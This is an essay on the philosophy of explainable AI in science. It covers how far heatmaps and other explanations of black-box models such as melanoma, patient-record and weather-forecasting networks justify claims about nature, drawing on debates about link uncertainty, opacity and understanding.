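# What explanations of black-box scientific models can tell us about natural phenomena

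## The question and the concepts it depends on

Scientists in many fields train machine learning models to predict natural phenomena, such as brain activity and river flow. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that they predict well but their users cannot follow how they get from an input to an answer. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have built methods that describe what such a model relies on, and scientists often interpret these descriptions as findings about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list recent examples from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine and the earth sciences. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about when interpreting explanations this way is justified.

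Suppose a microbiologist tests several thousand compounds on a culture of bacteria. She trains a neural network, a layered function with many adjustable numbers, to predict from a compound's structure whether it kills the bacteria. The network is right about most of the compounds she held out of training. She then uses a method that colours each atom according to its influence on the prediction, and in many compounds the colour is concentrated on the same small chemical group. In her paper, she writes that this group causes the antibacterial effect.

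She reached that sentence in several steps. She treated readings from a laboratory test as evidence about how compounds act on bacteria. She took the network's success on unseen compounds as a sign that it had captured this action, and she assumed that the coloured atoms correctly show what the network uses. Then she turned this account of the network into a statement about bacteria. Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others were right.

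### Data and phenomena

Scientists made the step from laboratory readings to bacteria before machine learning existed, and *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) gave the standard philosophical account of it. Its main example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter takes a series of thermometer readings, which differ slightly even when the equipment works well, and estimates the true value from their mean. The readings are data, and the melting point is the phenomenon, which no single reading has to match. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but not why a particular reading came out as it did, because the reading also depended on the purity of the sample, on the thermometer and on how someone applied and read it.

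According to Bogen and Woodward, phenomena have stable, repeatable characteristics that different procedures can detect, while data belong to the setting that produced them. For example, physicists at CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, in roughly 100 of some 290,000 bubble chamber photographs. A separate American group found it in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors, an entirely different kind of data. If an alleged effect appears in only one specialised body of data, Bogen and Woodward see that as a reason to suspect an artefact.

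The microbiologist's data are readings from small wells in a plastic plate. The readings depend on what each compound does to bacteria, but also on how pure the compound was, where its well sat on the plate and how long the culture had been growing. Her network learns about the phenomenon only through these readings, so it can also use any regularity that the plate or the choice of compounds introduced into them.

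### Training and opacity

Her network is an example of supervised learning, which Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, breaks down into five components: a system in the world, a dataset that researchers sample from it, a function from inputs to outputs, a model that computes this function, and an optimisation procedure. The dataset consists of pairs (*x*, *y*), here a compound and its recorded outcome. For each *x* the model returns a prediction *ŷ*, and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. The optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers inside it, to make the loss small. Researchers usually keep part of the dataset out of training as a test set, and a model generalises well if it also predicts accurately on this set. The test set normally comes from the same sampling as the training set,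 so accurate predictions on it are evidence that the model will predict well on further data of the same kind.

This procedure does not require an explanation of why *y* follows from *x*. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted a culture of modelling that tries to describe how nature generates data with one that judges algorithms only by how accurately they predict. Galit Shmueli argued in 2010 that explaining and predicting are different goals that require different choices at nearly every stage of an analysis, so the best predictive model may not be the best explanatory one.

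Philosophers mostly start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Boge notes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that a process can be opaque even if nothing about it is secret. Unless the code is proprietary, anyone with enough patience can look up the algorithm and the general form of the model. Opacity can concern how the model predicts or how it learned. The microbiologist can print out every parameter of her network, but she has no interpretation of them in terms of atoms, bonds and cells.

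### Explanations of models

Researchers who try to supply such readings have not agreed on what an explanation is or when a model counts as interpretable. *Position* (2024), which likens the field to applied statistics, describes it as still lacking an agreed basic terminology. The methods are easier to tell apart.

- Feature attribution assigns each input variable a number for its contribution to the model's output; SHAP and LIME are well-known examples.
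- A heatmap, or saliency map, displays the influence of each part of an input on top of the input itself, as with the microbiologist's coloured atoms.
- A counterfactual explanation is, as Buijsman (2026) puts it, the nearest alternative input for which the system returns a different output, for instance the smallest edit to a molecule that flips the prediction from "kills" to "does not kill".
- Concept methods such as TCAV relate the inner states of a network to ideas that people already have, such as stripes in a picture or rings in a molecule.
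- A circuit is an account of which internal parts of the network carry out which steps of its computation.

A circuit is a deeper explanation than a heatmap, and some researchers do not count it among the traditional methods. Oh and Jin still put the two in the same category for their purposes, because a correct circuit, like a correct heatmap, describes the network.

### Explanations of phenomena

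A scientific explanation is instead about a natural phenomenon. Räz's working definition is an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that …?" Philosophers have disagreed for some eighty years about what makes such an answer explanatory, and the main proposals require quite different things of the microbiologist.

Carl Hempel's law-based account, the deductive-nomological model, requires a sound deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with the derivation of Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. On this account, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. The best-known objection uses a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow from the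 height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. One can derive the height from the length of the shadow just as rigorously, but only the first derivation explains anything. Wesley Salmon added the case of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so Jones's failure to become pregnant follows from a true generalisation, even though the pills have nothing to do with it. Both examples bear directly on black-box models because they show that someone can predict an outcome correctly from a fact that does not explain it.

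The usual diagnosis is that the failed explanations do not cite causes. Salmon later developed a causal account on which an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that lead to an event, such as the paths and collision of two billiard balls. James Woodward developed an interventionist account that does not require continuous processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives its criterion: *C* causes *E* if there is a possible intervention on *C* that would change *E*, or the probability of *E*. An intervention here is an unconfounded manipulation, one that affects *E* only through *C*. On this account, a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Jones would not become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills, so the pills do not explain why he is not pregnant.

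On mechanistic accounts, an explanation must also describe the organised parts that produce an outcome and what each part does. The standard example is the nerve impulse, which is explained by describing the membrane, its ion channels and the order in which they open and close. A randomised trial, by contrast, can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver considers even Hodgkin and Huxley's celebrated model of the nerve impulse only a sketch, because it gave the channels a role but left out the molecular machinery that opens them. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation.

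Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher treated explanation as unification. For Kitcher, scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena, as Newton did when he brought falling bodies and planets under one theory.

The microbiologist says that the group causes the effect, without giving a mechanism or a law. This is a causal claim in the interventionist sense. It implies that fewer bacteria would die if a chemist made the compound without the group and changed nothing else that matters.

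### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

She might understand her network very well and learn nothing about bacteria. Computer scientists have disagreed about whether their methods are for understanding the model or the world. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig contrast Cynthia Rudin's view that an "explanation" in this field concerns how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, with that of Zachary Lipton, who allowed that the real goal might be to explore the structure of the data. Räz distinguishes the two aims by what someone wants to explain. Someone who wants to explain the model, the function it computes or its training is seeking understanding *of* the model. Understanding *with* the model means using it as part of an explanation of the dataset or the system in the world.

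Boge argues that in science, explaining a model is always a proximate aim, and the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena. (In a hospital, the ultimate aim might instead be that patients accept the more reliable treatment.) In *Interpretable machine learning*, the statisticians Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) likewise look beyond the model, defining interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships contained in data. They identify two sources of error: how well the model fits those relationships (predictive accuracy) and how well the interpretation fits what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy). They also distinguish interpretable machine learning from causal inference. The relationships it reveals are generally not causal, although they can suggest causal hypotheses to test in experiments.

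Understanding of the world can be explanatory or objectual. Explanatory understanding is grasping why or how something is the case, such as why electrons show interference. Objectual understanding is grasping a subject, such as quantum physics, and how its parts fit together. Oh and Jin stress that the connections a person grasps may be merely logical or probabilistic, so someone can have some objectual understanding without any explanation. For example, a microbiologist has some if she knows which chemical groups tend to accompany antibacterial activity and which of those groups tend to occur together. Boge suspects, however, that few people would call something scientifically understood if the experts had no explanation to share. Whether neural networks can provide explanatory understanding is also disputed. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, tries to resolve this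 dispute by first asking what conditions a network would have to meet. Emily Sullivan, whose work started much of the debate, thinks the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the model's opacity.

The last distinction is between how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, and how-actually explanations, which describe how it does. The microbiologist might propose that her chemical group tears holes in the bacterial membrane, and a colleague might propose that it blocks an enzyme inside the cell. Both proposals are how-possibly explanations, and both fit the heatmap.

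### The chain from *f* to *h* to *g*

Oh and Jin put the whole arrangement into a short notation, given here without their asterisks. Let *f* be the true function of the phenomenon, from inputs to outcomes: for every compound, whether it kills the bacteria under the conditions in question. Let *h* be the trained model, which the researcher selects from a set of candidate functions because it approximates *f*. An explanation method *E* takes the model and returns an explanation, *g* = *E*(*h*). The result is a chain,

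*f* ← *h* ← *g*

in which each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Thus *h* is a model of the phenomenon, whereas *g* is a model of *h*, one remove further from the world.

Each link has its own standard. Reliability is the degree to which the predictions of *h* match the outcomes that *f* gives. Faithfulness is the degree to which *g* correctly describes *h*. Oh and Jin call a phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation its structure, which goes beyond its predictive regularities. The function *f* pairs compounds with outcomes but doesn't include membranes and enzymes, which are part of what produces *f*.

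With these terms one can sort the statements that the microbiologist might make after looking at her heatmap.

| Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|
| The network's output depends strongly on the group. | The model *h* |
| Among the compounds in this collection, those with the group kill bacteria more often. | The function *f*, together with the mix of compounds in the collection |
| If a chemist removed the group from this compound, it would stop killing bacteria. | The effect of an intervention |
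| The group blocks an enzyme that the bacteria need. | The mechanism that produces *f* |

A faithful *g* directly supports the statement about the network. The open question is which claims about *f*, or about what produces *f*, a given *g* justifies, and what additional premises each claim needs. To infer the association among compounds from the network, the microbiologist needs a network that fits well enough and a method whose output also describes the data's distribution (some statisticians call such methods property descriptors). To extend the association to other collections, she needs reason to think that her compounds resemble them. To support the claim about removing the group, she needs either causal assumptions she can defend or a chemist to make the altered compound so that she can test it on bacteria.

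## How a trained model is connected to its target

The microbiologist's network predicts well on compounds she held out of training, and so far this is the only evidence connecting it to bacteria. Whether it is enough depends on what she wants to learn. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that link uncertainty, the lack of evidence for this connection, is a greater obstacle than opacity.

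Sullivan argues against a common view in the philosophy of science, that simple, idealised models give more understanding than complex ones. Simple models are easier to follow and show more clearly which factors make a difference. By that standard, a deep neural network, which has many layers, is a poor choice for understanding something. Sullivan begins her reply by asking why scientists can learn from a very simple model.

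### Schelling's model of segregation

Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many populations are segregated by race. He built a model that anyone can run with two types of coins on a checkerboard. The coins stand for people of two groups, and the empty squares stand for vacant houses. Each person wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be of the same type, so a coin moves to the closest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough rounds, the coins stop moving and the board is segregated, even though each person would have accepted being in the minority.

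Schelling asked whether individual preferences could produce segregation on their own, without institutional racism. His model shows that they could, which makes it a how-possibly explanation, but it does not show that they did so in any actual city. Showing that requires evidence about how people really choose where to live. W. A. V. Clark tested the model in the early 1990s and found limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause.

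If the evidence had instead shown that all segregation comes from institutional racism, the model would not explain segregation in any real city, even though the coins would move exactly as before. Sullivan concludes that a model's ability to explain a real phenomenon depends on evidence from outside the model. When Schelling introduced his model, no such evidence existed, so link uncertainty was high.

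### Why opacity might not matter

Sullivan next argues that people can learn from a model without knowing how a computer carries it out. A program can calculate a factorial, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in at least two ways, each with different steps. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't need to know which one the program uses. Likewise, the explanation of segregation stays the same whether someone runs Schelling's model in one programming language or another, or on a Go board. Nobody needs to follow a particular coin either, because the explanation is about the pattern that emerges. Sullivan calls hidden details like these implementation black boxes.

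She accepts that we could not use Schelling's model to explain segregation if we knew only that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, because we would not know that preferences drive the moves. Her argument therefore requires neural networks to be less opaque than that. She thinks they are, because modellers choose the architecture and the training procedure and use established statistical methods to make the result generalise. They can also use saliency maps to check roughly what a trained network relies on, and may find, for example, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

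### Three networks with the same opacity

Sullivan then compares three medical and psychological networks. She considers them equally opaque, but says that they differ in how much understanding they provide.

The network with the least link uncertainty distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs. Andre Esteva and colleagues published it in 2017 and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and they routinely use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. The network can help a doctor explain to a patient why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The researchers trained the network mainly on images of white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan holds that it still provides understanding, but for a narrower population.

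Her middle case is deep patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients and found a 15% gain in accuracy. One of them, Joel Dudley, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." The network was good at predicting schizophrenia, which physicians find difficult, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so test frequency did not help identify who would develop it. This suggests to Sullivan that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Its predictions point to correlations worth studying but do not explain why people fall ill.

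The network with the most link uncertainty predicts sexual orientation from faces. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained it on pictures of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it identified the gay person with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski presented this result as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features. However, the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan also cites independent research that goes against the theory.

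The comparison gives good reason to think that outside evidence matters. It can't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque, so we can't see what a more transparent network would have added. The third case even suggests that opacity is harmful, because the researchers discovered how weak the link was by examining the network. Sullivan reports in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that they used saliency maps and found that the network placed a lot of weight on makeup and hairstyle.

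### Whether scientists must also understand the network

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that it is still disputed whether reducing link uncertainty is enough for explanatory understanding. In the most detailed reply to Sullivan, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart (2022) argue for the stricter view that scientists must also understand the model to some extent. They agree with her that the model needs a suitable link to the phenomenon, but deny that our present understanding of neural networks is good enough.

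Their first objection is that a neural network differs from a program that computes factorials. The climate scientist knows a short rule that gives the factorial of any whole number, so she knows what the hidden part of her program computes. Nobody has such a rule even for recognising handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks for a network. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard dataset has correct labels for 70,000 of them. Nobody can state the trained network's function in a usable form either. Schelling, by contrast, chose his model's rule himself and could state it in a sentence. The objection is strong because Sullivan accepts that someone who knew only the inputs and outputs of Schelling's model could not explain anything with it.

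Räz and Beisbart also ask what kind of understanding Sullivan has in mind. Her examples show that networks predict accurately, offer how-possibly explanations and suggest hypotheses for further research. These are useful, but they fall well short of knowing why something happens. Räz and Beisbart doubt that the deep patient model provides even a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan says that it explains how one model can predict many diseases, but this is a fact about prediction and doesn't describe a possible cause of disease, as Schelling's model does for segregation. A network can come closer to describing a possible cause if the way it learns resembles the process being studied. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, a language model trained under conditions plausible for a child could show how certain constructions can be learned from sparse input. That would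 challenge the claim that children need innate knowledge to learn them.

Finally, Räz and Beisbart argue that ignorance about networks makes it harder to explain phenomena with them. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on sets of training images. Networks still fitted the shuffled data, which they could only do by memorising it. Researchers still do not fully understand why the same kinds of networks find patterns that generalise when the labels are correct, instead of memorising those too. If scientists do not know why a network succeeds, it may be relying on features that have nothing to do with why the phenomenon occurs.

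Räz and Beisbart argue that which features a network uses, and how it combines them, are facts about the network, so ignorance of them differs from link uncertainty. They add that the two kinds of ignorance cannot be neatly separated, because learning about the network can reduce link uncertainty and vice versa. They conclude that Sullivan is right if "understanding" means a degree of objectual understanding, and wrong if it means explanatory understanding.

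Their point about separability is more convincing than their appeal to generalisation. They hope for theorems that limit how badly a network can perform, which would make the network less likely to rely on spurious correlations. But such theorems depend on assumptions about the data. If position on the plate were correlated with bacterial death throughout the microbiologist's experiments, a network could rely on position and still generalise perfectly to further data from the same plates. She would find the flaw sooner by checking what her particular network uses.

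### What the link is supposed to reach

A different criticism is that "link uncertainty" covers more than one problem. Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, distinguish empirical failures of the link, where evidence for the connection between model and world is missing, from representational failures, where the data or the model misrepresent what researchers want to know about.

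Sullivan mostly welcomes the distinction in her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, and illustrates it with a network for pneumonia patients, which she describes in detail in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022). Medical researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could send them home. The neural network was the most accurate model they tried. But a more interpretable model, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals put people with asthma and pneumonia straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same thing, and they did not put it into use. The data showed how patients fared with hospital treatment, but the decision to send someone home depends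 on how they would fare without it.

Shech and Tamir also propose that scientists use a machine learning model to understand the relationships among features represented by the data. On this view, scientists should not expect the model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan objects that this focuses on the model, when scientists want to understand the world and use relationships in data to do so. In her view, a model prompts an explanation that other research has to support.

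Her objection is only partly fair. The low death rate among asthma patients was in the hospital records before anyone trained a network on them, so a person who learns about it is learning about more than a model. But she is right that scientists rarely care about records for their own sake, which was also Bogen and Woodward's point about data and phenomena. The two positions are compatible if Shech and Tamir are describing what a network supports by itself and Sullivan is describing what it supports together with other evidence.

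Shech and Tamir also disagree with Sullivan about opacity. They accept that some hidden details matter no more than the colour of the ink on a map, but argue that others are more like the map's layout and cannot be dismissed in advance, although they too may turn out not to matter. Sullivan answers that relevance always depends on the target, and that even the programming language matters to someone who wants to know how a deployed system will behave. She adds that the features a network relies on are important to someone studying a phenomenon when working out how to reduce link uncertainty. This brings her close to Räz and Beisbart, but they still differ over whether knowledge of the network is a requirement in its own right or only one way of finding out which links need evidence.

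### Toy models or phenomenological models

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks that Sullivan chose the wrong comparison. Schelling's model is a toy model, which is extremely simple and highly idealised. Jensen argues that machine learning models are more like phenomenological models, which describe how a system behaves without giving the mechanism behind it. A curve that a hydrologist fits to past rainfall and river levels would be an example. Such a model has an empirical basis from the start, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it captures, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. She also thinks that Sullivan overstates how far these models provide explanations, including how-possibly ones.

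Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) find in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people who build machine learning models are mostly indifferent to the theories of the discipline in which they use them.

Schelling knew his mechanism completely, because he had invented it, but did not know whether it operated in any city. The microbiologist, by contrast, has a network fitted to measurements of real bacteria but has no idea how the chemical group would kill them. Jensen's diagnosis also applies to the sexual orientation network, because the relationship between the pictures and the labels was real but the researchers were wrong about the reason for it.

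Some uncertainty is about the link between a model and its target rather than about the mechanism. If the microbiologist's network relies on where each compound sat on the plate, there is no mechanism in bacteria for her to find. Before she looks for one, she needs evidence that the dependency exists outside her own experiment.

### Representation without resemblance

So far the debate has assumed that a network represents its target in some way. In *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), Sullivan examines this assumption and rejects the ML representation hypothesis, the view that networks cannot give us understanding of phenomena because they do not represent them. The hypothesis may seem plausible on the similarity view of representation, which holds that a model must sufficiently resemble its target to represent it. Neural networks seem to lack this resemblance. The melanoma network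 works on images resized to 299 by 299 pixels and stored as arrays of colour values, and it finds patterns through calculations that have no counterpart in skin.

Her argument again starts from toy models. No city resembles Schelling's board, where moving costs nothing and people care about only one thing, but scientists still learn from it. The philosopher James Nguyen explains this by saying that a model represents a target if we can draw true inferences about the target from it, given the right interpretative function. An interpretative function works like the key to a map, turning facts about the model into claims about the world. Nguyen's example is a photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted. It looks less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

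In Schelling's model, segregation on the board is inevitable. The function that translates the model's results into claims about a city has to weaken this to the claim that weak preferences make the city susceptible to segregation.

Sullivan thinks connecting a neural network to its target takes two translations. First, an explanation method translates the network's weights into features that people can understand, such as differences in pigmentation. Then an interpretative function translates the statement that the network relies on these features into a claim about moles, for instance that such differences indicate a possible melanoma. The individual weights do not have to represent anything.

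This answers the objection from resemblance, but it relies heavily on the interpretative function. We know how to read the inverted photograph and resized images because we know how someone altered them. Nobody designed the relationship between a network's features and melanoma, so researchers have to discover it, and they need evidence that the resulting claims are true. Link uncertainty therefore remains, in effect, as uncertainty about the interpretative function. Sullivan acknowledges that the right function may be unknown and that opacity may become a problem here.

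Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, largely agrees with Sullivan that these networks represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealised models. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) disputes this for ordinary networks. On more demanding accounts, scientists establish representation through particular acts of interpretation, which are missing when they simply train a standard network on data. Accounts based on inference, like Nguyen's, are easier to satisfy, but applying them to any network that predicts well risks making representation trivial. The paper proposes using theory in the network's design. For example, researchers who build a constraint from physics into the architecture specify something about how the model relates to its target before training starts.

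Sullivan also offers a fallback for people who insist on resemblance, who can set aside representation and ask whether a model's idealisations, the ways it distorts its target, are harmful. Her "idealization failure hypothesis" is that networks fail to provide understanding when their idealisations fail. The hypothesis is still mainly a research programme and can't yet be used as a test, because she doesn't have an account of when idealisations fail.

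### How the cost of error changes the evidence required

How much evidence is enough may also depend on the consequences of a wrong claim. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. Many of them hold that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan applies this view to neural networks and argues that it holds even if the researchers' question and target stay the same.

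Emma Pierson and colleagues studied racial bias in police stops in the United States using records in which officers had noted the driver's race. They pointed out that officers could be mistaken, and suggested asking the people stopped for their race or having a third party judge it from licence photographs. The choice among these sources could determine whether an analysis finds bias, and a false finding of no bias would hinder reform.

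How a model is connected to its target affects what researchers should require of it. The melanoma network finds the type of relationship that medicine already recognises. The sexual orientation network was supposed to support a connection between faces and character traits, and earlier theories of this kind served to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that researchers need more outside evidence before they accept such a connection. They also need better evidence that the explanation method has correctly identified what the network relies on. She calls these the external and internal problems of opacity. The internal problem is a further concession to her critics, since it means that researchers sometimes do have to know more about the network.

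It seems right that the consequences of a mistake should affect when someone acts on a claim. A heatmap is enough reason for the microbiologist to order an inexpensive follow-up test, but not for anyone to give the compound to patients. Sullivan goes further and says that the stakes affect whether a model can explain a phenomenon, which is harder to accept. The stakes don't change whether the chemical group kills bacteria or how strong the evidence for it is. They change how confident the microbiologist should be before she relies on the explanation or publishes it.

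### What reduces link uncertainty

Several philosophers have adopted low link uncertainty as the main condition for getting more than predictions out of a network, according to *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*. Sullivan leaves the question of how to reduce link uncertainty largely to the standards of each discipline. For the deep patient model, she mentions further statistical models, clinical trials and longitudinal studies. Elsewhere she says that the evidence needed depends on the type of claim. Checking that several models agree may be enough to establish a strong statistical correlation, but a causal claim needs conventional empirical research in addition to the model.

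Link uncertainty therefore depends on the claim that someone wants to make with a network. For the microbiologist, it is much lower for the association in her collection than for the effect of removing the group. Agreement among models shows that a pattern is not a quirk of one network, but ten networks trained on the same flawed plates can all learn the same flaw.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that the predictive success of systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, is evidence that they accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. This is a version of the no miracles argument, which holds that science's predictive success is best explained by the approximate truth of its theories. McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models*, argues that predictive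 success is insufficient evidence of having found a mechanism, because in the kinds of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same observed relationships.

Sullivan's cases suggest that the answer depends on which predictions succeed. All three of her networks predicted well on data like their training data, yet one of them relied on makeup. Such success is evidence for an association in the population that the researchers sampled. If the microbiologist's network also predicted correctly for new compounds tested in another laboratory, on different plates, she could rule out many artefacts of her own experiment. But to rule out that the group merely accompanies whatever kills the bacteria, she would need to test the altered compound.

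Once the microbiologist has run that test, it may be unclear what her network still contributes. Sullivan raises this worry herself and replies that a model continues to explain after its link to the target is established. This is true of Schelling's model. Clark studied real people's preferences, but understanding how mild preferences add up to a segregated city still requires the model. The microbiologist's network does not seem to have a comparable role. If the altered compound no longer kills bacteria, the experiment itself is the evidence that the group matters, and the network adds nothing to the account of how it works.

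It contributed earlier, by identifying one chemical group among several thousand compounds as worth testing. Motesharei (2026) argues in *Exploration Before Representation* that scientists often use machine learning models this way, exploring possibilities first and leaving the question of what the model represents for later.

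## What a successful prediction lacks as an explanation

Users of a network can have strong evidence connecting it to its target and still be unable to say why anything happens. Weather forecasting is an example. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained deep neural networks to predict four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The networks took in values of the same variables from two earlier times, with some information on topography and sunlight. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, yet 32 of the networks together forecast almost as accurately as one of the best traditional models, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Later networks have outperformed traditional models.

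Beisbart asks whether the users of such a network understand why the weather behaves as it does. A forecaster whose network correctly predicts a hot day may know how to train the network and read its inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

### Conditions for understanding why

Beisbart does not want his answer to depend on one theory of explanation, so he collects conditions that many accounts share. They are modelled on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. To understand why something is the case, a person needs:

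- **An explanation (E).** Beisbart treats this as an argument that leads to a statement of what happened. It must also contain something that makes it explanatory, such as a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern, and it must leave out irrelevant information.
- **Correctness (T).** The explanation can be highly idealised, but it must be true or fit the data in central respects.
- **Acceptance (B1).** The person believes the explanation, or at least accepts it in some way.
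- **Ability to reason with it (B2).** On Alison Hills's account, this includes putting the explanation in one's own words and working out what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.
- **Justification (J).** The person has good reason to accept the explanation.

The last condition is the easiest to dispute. Few accounts of understanding mention it, and Hills explicitly denies that understanding requires knowing that an explanation is right. But the forecaster already has difficulty meeting the first condition.

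### The prediction as an argument

If the network provides an explanation, the obvious place to look for it is in the step from input to output. Beisbart reconstructs this step as an argument. With *h* for the trained network, as before, it goes like this:

1. Today, the weather variables have the values *x*.
2. Tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way that *h* specifies.
3. So tomorrow, the variables will have the values *h*(*x*).

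Anything explanatory would have to be in the second premise, which is only the claim that a very complicated function gives the right answers. This claim is not a known law of nature, and it contains no information about causes or mechanisms. It also does not obviously unify different phenomena. The networks forecast the weather from many starting conditions, but there is no reason to expect them to predict how other fluids behave.

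A traditional weather simulation can also be written as an argument, but its premises include the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. These equations follow from conservation laws and apply to many systems besides the atmosphere. A person who only runs the simulation may not understand it any better than our forecaster understands her network. But the people who wrote the simulation had to build these equations into it, while nobody had to supply the network with anything comparable.

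The simulation may be opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nobody can follow all its calculations. This opacity matters less here, since scientists still know which laws the simulation contains. The forecaster, by contrast, lacks a description of what her network does in terms of air, heat and pressure.

Beisbart allows that the network may contain an explanation, since the second premise might break down into simpler assumptions, one of which might be a law or identify a cause. He argues that nobody knows this just from training the network and using it successfully. Researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had built other parts of Newtonian mechanics into it. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

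A further difficulty arises if the forecaster wants to explain a thunderstorm. The network's output is a long list of numbers, and many different lists would count as a thunderstorm, so an argument that ends in one particular list contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena applies here too. Beisbart considers the difficulty secondary because some networks output a label such as "thunderstorm" directly. The microbiologist's network, for instance, predicts whether a compound kills bacteria. But her second premise, that compounds affect bacteria in whatever way her network's function specifies, is still no better than the forecaster's.

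### What the forecaster can still have

Some of the conditions can be met in a weaker sense. The forecaster can accept the second premise because of the network's track record. She can also accept that the network contains the correct explanation without knowing what that explanation is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is yourself.

She might even have evidence for it. Earlier temperature and air pressure help to explain later temperature, and it would be surprising if a network predicted well from such variables but misrepresented the relationships between them. However, the network may provide only a how-possibly explanation. She must also already know something about how weather works to recognise these variables as explanatory.

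If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would plausibly be tracking laws or mechanisms. Beisbart does not object to this in principle, but he thinks that present networks usually have too narrow a range, so they could succeed by using correlations instead. His argument will become weaker as networks become more general. Even then, the forecaster would have learned that an explanation exists but would still be unable to state it.

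She can also acquire some of the abilities that understanding requires. After running the network many times, she may develop a sense of which conditions lead it to predict thunderstorms, and she can change the input to see how the forecast changes. Beisbart says this gives her some objectual understanding, because she grasps connections in the weather, but not explanatory understanding, because her inferences do not start from an explanation.

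He adds that if she needs the network for every inference, the person and computer understand only in combination. This seems less convincing, because meteorologists also need computers to get forecasts out of the Navier-Stokes equations. The important difference is that the meteorologists can state the equations and reason about them.

Reproducing a phenomenon is not enough to explain it. If it were, explaining would be no different from describing. Beisbart points out that fitting a bell curve to people's heights does not explain why they have that distribution. This is a problem for the view that networks provide a new kind of explanation, which older theories of explanation fail to recognise.

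### How a network works and what it has learned

Researchers have to learn more about the network to find out whether the second premise contains an explanation. Boge has argued since 2022 that neural networks are opaque in two ways. People may not know *how* a network learns and computes its predictions, or *what* it has learned from the data.

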